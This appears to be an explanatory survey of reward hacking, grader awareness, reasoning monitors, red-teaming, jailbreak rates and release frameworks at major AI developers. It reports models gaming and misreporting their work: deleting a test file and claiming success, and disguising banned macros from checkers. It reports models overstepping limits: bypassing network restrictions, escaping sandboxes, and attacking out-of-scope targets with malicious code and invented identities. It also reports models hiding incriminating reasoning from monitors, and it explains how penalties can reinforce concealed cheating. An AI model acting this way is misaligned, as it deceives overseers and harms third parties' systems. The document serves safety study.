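Anthropic checks for reward hacking by reviewing what its models do during training. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across training. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

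Most notably, the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2% of episodes it gained more access than the environment intended, for example by slipping commands into the arguments of a tool call. Telling the model not to do these things didn't always stop it. The percentages are small, but the number of episodes is very large. A million episodes would include about 500 attempts to bypass the network restrictions, 100 successes and 2,000 cases of extra access. The model used the network access only to complete its task, but GRPO or any similar method would still reinforce the successful bypasses.

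Anthropic reviewed the training of Mythos 5 in the same way. The model sometimes guessed what a hidden test would catch and submitted work designed to pass the test instead of fulfilling the request. It also presented answers it had already found to be wrong in its reasoning, and recovered reference solutions from git history and build caches. Anthropic gives no rates for these behaviours, so readers can't tell whether hacking became more or less common between the two models.

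### When a model privately expects a grader

A model can also adapt to a grader without mentioning it. Anthropic looks for this with tools that briefly describe a model's activations in ordinary language. In one training episode, Mythos Preview used macros despite instructions to avoid macros, Python and scripts, and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. One tool's description of its activations at that point included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

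In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in its text. Anthropic calls such cases rare and didn't test whether the hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

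Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 showed unspoken awareness of a grader in coding environments. It translated the activations at 50 random tokens per episode, and a Claude model judged whether the episode showed such awareness. Awareness was *nominal* if the model only registered that a grader existed, and *exploitative* if it considered how to satisfy the grader. In environments where Anthropic saw a high risk of grader exploitation, about 24% of episodes showed awareness and about 6% showed exploitative awareness. In low-risk environments, the figures were about 3% and 0.5%.

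The model's awareness of being graded grew during training in the high-risk environments. To test whether this affected its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct and said less often that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, although the solutions themselves seemed to change little. Some of the reward had therefore been for describing the work in ways that graders scored highly.

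These habits may not carry over fully to real use, because the model showed little awareness of a grader in Anthropic's internal deployment. But that awareness can't be the only cause of the habits, because when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real requests, the habits became less common while awareness fell only modestly.

Anthropic found no significant harm to the model's alignment, but two limitations weaken that conclusion. It ran these experiments on a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final model in important ways. It also didn't test whether strengthening the representation would make the model cheat more.

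### Whether capability training weakens refusals

Long training on mathematics and code could weaken refusals even if the model never cheats. If a batch contains no harmful requests, the reward does not reinforce refusing them. The penalty for drifting from the reference model offers some protection, but developers can set it very low, as DeepSeek did for R1.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that reasoning training can make models follow instructions less faithfully, especially in long answers, and that long visible reasoning gives attackers more to exploit. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examines how refusals fail in reasoning models. It uses a probe trained to estimate from a model's internal state whether the model would refuse, and repairs the refusals by fine-tuning on selected safety data.

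*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), by contrast, found that training with verifiable rewards improved reasoning without degrading safety. That conclusion depends on certain assumptions and applies only to this kind of reward. Many reasoning models also learn by imitating another model's solutions, which could weaken refusals even if verifiable rewards don't.

Safety training can also reduce a model's reasoning ability, an effect known as the *safety tax*. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond from 49.24 to 47.54, whereas the score was 49.68 after reinforcement learning for safety. The drop amounts to only three or four of the test's 198 questions, so it is weak evidence of a safety tax.

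As Anthropic's models have become more capable, their safety has sometimes improved and sometimes declined. Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6, yet it cooperated with misuse less than half as often in Anthropic's adversarial tests, without over-refusing more often. Mythos 5 was more capable still, but it did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on several measures of misuse. It was also much easier to manipulate while browsing. Without added safeguards, 29.7% of injection attempts succeeded against it, compared with 5.9% against Mythos Preview, although updated safeguards reduced both figures to zero. The models differed in both safety and capability training, so these comparisons can't show which caused the changes in safety.

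### Repairing the environment and penalising the exploit

The most direct remedy for reward hacking is to remove the opportunity, as NVIDIA did by deleting fixes from a project's history. Developers can also discard impossible tasks or reward the model for reporting that it can't complete them. If no honest attempt can earn the reward, training can reinforce only cheating. In tests of Mythos Preview, repeated failure strengthened the model's internal representations of desperation, and these faded once it hacked the test.

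In September 2026, after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. A more capable agent can find loopholes that the environment's designers missed.

If a loophole remains, a developer can penalise attempts that use it, but first has to detect them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. A model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and adding hidden tests barely improved detection. Ambiguous cases are harder, and if the judge penalises only obvious cheating, subtle cheating becomes the easiest way to earn a reward.

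### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

A less obvious remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt describes the exploit as acceptable in this setting, so a model that uses it isn't disobeying anyone. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with such prompts learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to. The prompt seems to change what else the model learns from the exploit. Without it, training reinforces cheating as a form of rule-breaking, which may be why the effects spread to other behaviour.

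Inoculation doesn't stop the hacking itself. The model still practises the exploit during training instead of the intended skill, and it may use the exploit again when a later prompt resembles the one from training. *Conditional misalignment* warns about hidden triggers, and a developer may miss this one by testing the model only without the special prompt.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to teach the same idea in advance, by training a model on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief, expressed it under direct questioning, adversarial prompting and debate, and judged its own hacking more favourably. It still became misaligned when it learned to hack, so a model's stated views on hacking are a poor guide to how learning to hack will affect it.

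### Adding preference and safety data

Developers can mix safety and preference tasks into capability training, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so that some updates keep reinforcing refusals and honest behaviour. The choice of tasks matters. Hacker-Opus, for example, already refused ordinary harmful requests, so training on more of these requests would probably have helped little. It needed training on agent tasks with a visible grader, where the highest reward goes to an honest attempt or an admission of failure.

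*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also recommends combining rewards so that models become at once more accurate, better grounded in evidence and more willing to abstain. But a preference reward often comes from a model judge, which the model being trained can also exploit. In Mythos 5's training, grader awareness was most common in environments where a model graded the agent's behaviour.

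### Monitoring the reasoning without teaching concealment

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch a plan to cheat that would be hard to spot in a long log of commands. Labs could also lower the reward whenever the monitor finds such a plan, but critics say this may teach the model to leave the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway.

GRPO's arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task that it can't complete honestly. Eight fail honestly, six cheat after stating the plan, and two cheat without stating it. A successful cheat earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and any attempt that incurs a penalty gets −1. The advantages are:

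| Attempt | No penalty | Penalty for a stated plan | Penalty for the cheating itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure (8) | −1.00 | +0.38 | +1.00 |
| Cheats, plan stated (6) | +1.00 | −1.13 | −1.00 |
| Cheats, plan unstated (2) | +1.00 | +1.89 | −1.00 |

Penalising a model for stating plans to cheat nearly doubles the reinforcement for cheating silently. It also reinforces honest failure, so the model may cheat less overall, but the remaining cheating is harder to see.

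Developers can penalise what the model does without penalising its reasoning, as in the last column, and still use the monitor to find and repair faulty environments. Complicated exploits may also be difficult to carry out without written reasoning, which would limit how much a model can hide. Anthropic generally avoids rewarding reasoning for how it reads, but a training accident exposed the reasoning of Mythos Preview and other recent models to some pressure of this kind.

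A model's reasoning may be incomplete even if developers don't reward or penalise it. Mythos 5's awareness of graders almost never appeared in its reasoning, and a monitor that read this reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than analysis of the model's activations did. In a few environments, including a card puzzle, the reasoning became an unreadable mixture of invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, often with no mention of it in the model's reasoning. Reading activations gives developers a second source of evidence, but a penalty based on activations could create the same incentive to hide.

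### How often current models cheat

Besides resistance to injections, Gray Swan measures cheating in models from different developers. The reward-hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. A model's score is the average across the scenarios, and the public ranking covers 20 models. The table combines figures from the tracker with those for the two Claude models from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*:

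| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate. TechRadar reports rates of 10% or more for models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot, and for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan says the target cheating rate should be very close to 0%, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

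The test has only 25 scenarios, and the average score doesn't show how cheating is spread across them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, as would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but outsiders therefore can't check whether the scenarios resemble their own work.

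Other benchmarks produce quite different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* describes CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety test that plants a file containing the answer in every task. OpenAI's Astra had the lowest rate there too, but still used the planted answers in 48.2% of trials, while Grok 4.6 had the highest rate, at 81.5%.

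CheatBench didn't explicitly forbid the models to use the file, so it counts some behaviour as cheating that a user might consider resourceful. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate varied widely by type of task, from 5% in the game tasks to 100% in the tasks that involved complex reports or factual knowledge.

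## Testing and red-teaming before release

Before release, a developer tests a model's capabilities (what it could do for someone who wants to cause harm), its safeguards (whether they hold when people attack them) and its alignment (how it behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it). A good result on one test doesn't imply a good result on another. For example, a model that could explain how to grow a dangerous virus may refuse every request to do so, but still break into a server to finish an ordinary task.

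### What the model could do

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of virology with 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. A group of 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. Astra scored 55.8%, above OpenAI's warning level of 31%, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

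Astra also declined some of the questions, because OpenAI had trained it to avoid such subjects. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, so OpenAI recalculates the score with every refusal counted as correct, which gives 63.1%. Astra's score was above the warning level with or without this adjustment. But on a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the adjustment raised its score from 63.3% to 90%, past the warning level of 80%.

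SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation instead. If a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and refuses 30, its score is 50% unadjusted, 71% by SecureBio's method and 80% by OpenAI's.

Question sets test a model's knowledge, but a real attack also requires carrying out a long project. OpenAI's security experts therefore asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a version without some of the browser's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

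Anthropic has also measured how much a model helps human experts. Thezvi quotes the system card's account of an exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

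A capability score can be too high if the model has seen the material before. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one it recalled. It scored 31.5% on a version built from flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since ExploitBench gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds.

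A test can also contain clues to its answers. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to find the proteins that bind to a target, without being told that each set of five contained only one that did. Some versions of the model from partway through training inferred this from a computer setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

### Whether the safeguards hold

In one test of Astra's trained resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts that would get past its older models, then tried the same prompts on Astra. Astra withheld the harmful help on 98.2% of prompts in the most severe biology category and 91.5% of those about cyberattacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so on 10.3% and 59%.

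That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers were trying to beat models like Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra's score doesn't just reflect training against the same attackers. Because a fixed list of prompts can't be adjusted when Astra refuses, OpenAI also uses attackers that read each answer and change their approach. In that test, Astra succeeds only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

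Neither test includes the classifiers that protect the public product. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests that it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also refused harmless requests more often, allowing 95.3% of them, down from 99%.

### What the model does unprompted

Alignment tests give a model an ordinary task and an opportunity to misbehave. To test Astra, OpenAI used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark where models break into a program to retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test system, which was easier to break into but which the model had no permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never attacked it and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

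The UK AI Security Institute got a worse result in a different situation. It gave Astra difficult simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task. Its methods included writing malicious code for open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive the projects' developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. Other models simulated all the tools, so no real project was harmed, and Astra often considered that the environment might be fake.

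Both results can be right, because OpenAI's test covered only two planted services. A model could learn to leave the testing system alone and still interfere with other people's systems.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic ran a similar but larger test, placing its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

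### Which version the results describe

A developer saves snapshots of a model throughout training and may also make a *helpful-only* version, which has no safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that most tests used the final snapshot with safeguards, while some tests of dangerous capabilities used the helpful-only version. For the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic chose between the two versions depending on whether a test concerned the model's underlying ability or what the public would encounter.

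A helpful-only version shows what an attacker might get if every safeguard failed, but it isn't always more capable than the ordinary version. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored higher, with 0.45 against 0.42. OpenAI compares the more worrying result with its threshold, and on both tests that result was well below it.

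Outside testers often receive an earlier version of a model than the one released. METR, an organisation that studies how well AI can work on its own, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi, this version was stronger at AI research than the released one, so testing it is a cautious way to judge the released model's research ability. It is less suitable for testing refusals, because later training can strengthen or weaken them.

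Some tests have to happen long before release, because employees start using a model while it is still in development. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to staff on 24 February 2026. It published the system card six weeks later.

Testing a model with fewer safeguards is risky. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had reported incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of the test set-ups, their controls and the models' growing abilities.

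### Who does the attacking

A developer's own red-teamers can have the most access. Many of the OpenAI red-teamers who tested Astra could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, neither of which the public can see. They retried old jailbreaks, varied them systematically and used automated attackers to search for new ones. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single A100 chip for 23 years, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

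OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms, which combined human experts with automated methods. They had *grey-box* access, so they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request but not everything inside the system. OpenAI judged jailbreaks first by how much forbidden behaviour they made possible, then by how much of the model's ability remained when the request was disguised. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met these criteria.

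Public competitions bring in people whom a developer might never think to hire. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Contestants don't know which models they are attacking, and Gray Swan uses the successful attacks in its benchmarks.

A bug bounty pays people for the flaws they find instead of the hours they work. Universal jailbreaks are especially valuable finds. Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards through a bug bounty, internal red-teaming and testing by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, the company said that none of the hackers who had tried to bypass the safeguards had succeeded. But the system card described a bypass as extremely difficult but not impossible, and Amazon's researchers found one soon after launch.

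### What outside testers receive

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and lets outside teams use their own methods. The developer still decides what access they get. The table shows what Astra's system card reports about its outside testers:

| Tester | Access to Astra | Time | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI | Near-final version, with fast access and visible reasoning for two days | Three days | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
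| UK AI Security Institute | Model and its reasoning | "Limited", no figure given | Attacks outside its task in 60 of 499 runs |
| SecureBio | Pre-release version, helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards | Not stated | Helpful-only version reached 83% of published performance when rebuilding biological AI models |
| Irregular, a security company | Tests in sandboxes without public internet | Not stated | Solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for Sol |
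| Four private red-teaming firms | Grey-box access to the safeguards | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Testers can conclude less when they have only a short time with a model. The UK institute couldn't finish testing whether monitors would catch Astra misbehaving during agent tasks. Apollo cautioned that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had little time and partly because Astra often remarked that it was being tested.

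In July 2025 the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. Such flaws could let an outsider attack the user even if the model refuses every harmful request. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI also gave the US government a preview of the models' capabilities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

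### What a clean result can rule out

If a model never fails in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate may still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Seeing no failures in 100 trials therefore rules out failure rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

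This bound applies only to situations like those tested, as Apollo's test of Astra shows. Astra's task was to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. In 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause, and Astra falsified no labels. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/20,000, or 0.015%, which would still allow up to 150 failures in a million such runs. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs, more than 11 times the bound.

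Small tests easily miss rare behaviour. When the UK institute's instructions ruled out internet access, Astra's failure rate was 0.4%. With 100 runs instead of 500, the institute would have had a 67% chance of seeing no failures.

### From one attempt to fifty

Attackers can keep trying, so a low success rate per attempt may not be much protection. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

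$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks measure the chance that a jailbreak gets help with chemical or biological weapons in one attempt. The last two columns apply the formula to its November 2026 results:

| Model | Type of weapon | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, if independent | 50 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
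| Gemini 4 Neon | Chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose 1.4% of attacks always work on a model and the rest never do. Repeating an attack 50 times would then be no more likely to work than trying it once. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on later attempts, and one who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it. The developer may also notice the attempts and ban the account. The true figure for 50 attempts could therefore be well below or above 51%.

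In Gray Swan's tests of injected instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an 8.5% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts, averaged over many scenarios. How much that chance would rise with more attempts depends on how much the scenarios differ in difficulty. After 100 attempts, it would be about 45% if all the scenarios were equally hard to attack, but still 8.5% if the model always failed in 8.5% of them and never in the rest.

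Skill differs between attackers too. In competition figures that Gray Swan publishes for 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of those messages broke a model. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever broke one. If everyone had sent the average of more than 1,200 messages, and each message had a 2.8% chance of working, practically everyone would have succeeded. Some of the others probably gave up early, but a few skilled attackers can still account for much of the risk.

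### Why attack rates from different tests don't compare

Within Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks, it is reasonable to compare models. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's for chemical weapons and about twice as high for biological ones. Rates from different tests are another matter:

| Test | What counts as one try | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, chemical misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra | One jailbreak attempt, with one or several messages | 1.4% |
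| OpenAI, severe biology jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra | One prompt written in advance | 1.8% |
| Anthropic, short cyberattack tasks, Fable 5.1 | Up to 400 turns by an automated attacker | 4.5% |
| Gray Swan, injected instructions, GPT-6 Astra | 15 attempts at a scenario | 8.5% |

The model with the highest rate in the table isn't necessarily the weakest, because the tests cover different kinds of harm and were run under different conditions. Fable's attacker had far more opportunities than a single prompt gives. OpenAI switched off the outside safeguards for its biology test, whereas Anthropic's tested the safeguards themselves.

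The choice of attacks affects test results as much as the number of tries does. A model will look weaker if its developer keeps only the attacks that still work than if the developer also counts old ones that no longer do. A fair comparison needs the same requests, attackers, number of attempts and grading rules for every model, with each model's safeguards set up as they are in the product.

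## Deciding whether to release

Knowing that 1.4% of attacks succeed isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Someone also has to decide which abilities are dangerous, what protection each one requires and who judges whether that protection is good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answer these questions in published frameworks, which they wrote themselves and can change.

### OpenAI's thresholds

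OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without people |
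| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits significant flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

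A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls that protect the model itself. A model rated High only in self-improvement needs just the security controls. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Test results become a decision in five steps:

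1. OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with warning levels that it set beforehand.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads a report on the results. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests such as expert red-teaming.
3. If the model has crossed one, a second report lists the ways harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that it works and the remaining risk.
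4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides.

OpenAI's advisory group can't block a release. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but they have no vote.

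The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for how much may remain. For this reason, the April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". A figure would be hard to defend, since nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. But without one, two careful readers of the same reports could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the rules.

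In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had published no replacement by early December. The ratings for its November models, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still use the High and Critical levels. Astra and Sol both reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach High in self-improvement.

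The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the first Critical rating came before the update. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, described its safeguards and judged them sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later. Whether this followed the rule depends on whether a blog post can specify a standard. The post described what OpenAI had done but included no separate requirement for readers to check it against.

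### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set safeguards for each level of model capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on *Risk Reports* and a roadmap of planned safety work, with a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix containing notes on the old levels. It relies more on a written argument about overall risk and less on a fixed list of measures for each level.

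Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and staff could anonymously report violations to that officer. An April 2026 change gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose Anthropic's board. The trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This lets the trust challenge the company's reasoning but not veto a model.

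The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets *critical capability levels* in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a *safety case* before releasing the model. For AI research abilities, it also does this before using the model internally at large scale. Internal councils, not an outside body, review the company's response.

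A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer claims that criminals can't use its model to hack into hospitals. OpenAI's framework suggests three ways to support this: the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, monitors catch misuse before it does much damage, and only trusted people can use the model's most dangerous abilities. A test in which the model resists 91.5% of jailbreak prompts supports the first but doesn't prove the whole claim. The developer also has to show that the monitors catch enough of the remaining 8.5%, including prompts disguised in ways that might also fool the monitors. Writing the argument down shows which test result the decision depends on most.

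### Release, repair or hold back

OpenAI chose to add safeguards to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. It trained the model to refuse more reliably and added monitors to all public use of Astra with tools. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. In ChatGPT the user can then review the action, while a task running through the API ends. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

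OpenAI also accepted a known weakness in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. But it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and OpenAI judged that this improvement mattered more. Some of the drop may result from the weakness itself, because monitors that read the model's reasoning probably raised some of the flags, and they can miss misbehaviour that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

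A developer can also change the model itself. Before releasing the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI found that they were easier to jailbreak than before, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. thezvi notes that this only partly made up for the lost resistance.

Limiting access suits a model whose abilities help both defenders and attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners who would use it for defensive security work. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and reports that more than 40 other organisations got access. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In one test on the Firefox browser it produced 181 working attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.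 The restriction gave defenders time to repair their software and Anthropic time to develop safeguards. By June, Anthropic considered the safeguards good enough to release Fable 5 to the public.

OpenAI had tried something similar in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to write fake news. It released larger versions in stages from May and the complete model in November. The harms it feared never appeared, and by then other developers had comparable models. The engineer Chip Huyen argued at the time that the staged release wasn't very useful because others could easily replicate the work. Restricting Mythos Preview likewise helps only until competitors build a comparable model.

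On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model didn't always report accurately what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. OpenAI held the model back because of this behaviour, not because it had reached a High or Critical threshold, all of which concern what a model can do.

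Outsiders can't tell where that bar is. OpenAI hasn't published a maximum rate of misleading reports that it would accept in a released model. In November it released the GPT-6.2 models, although they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. But they may well have been more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, and they matched GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

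The most recent delay is Anthropic's, and accounts of it differ. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, put off the public release of Anthropic's latest model by six weeks and limited staff use of it. Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says instead that the six-week delay applies to the pretraining of new frontier models, and that Anthropic decided on it independently of any security incident.

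Both may be partly right. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, and has separately limited one model's internal use. He doesn't say there how long either measure will last, so the six weeks could apply to pretraining while the release waits for the classifiers.

### Why the checks now come earlier

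A check just before release can't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models that weren't publicly available entered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI now requires a research model to pass one safety review before staff use it and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

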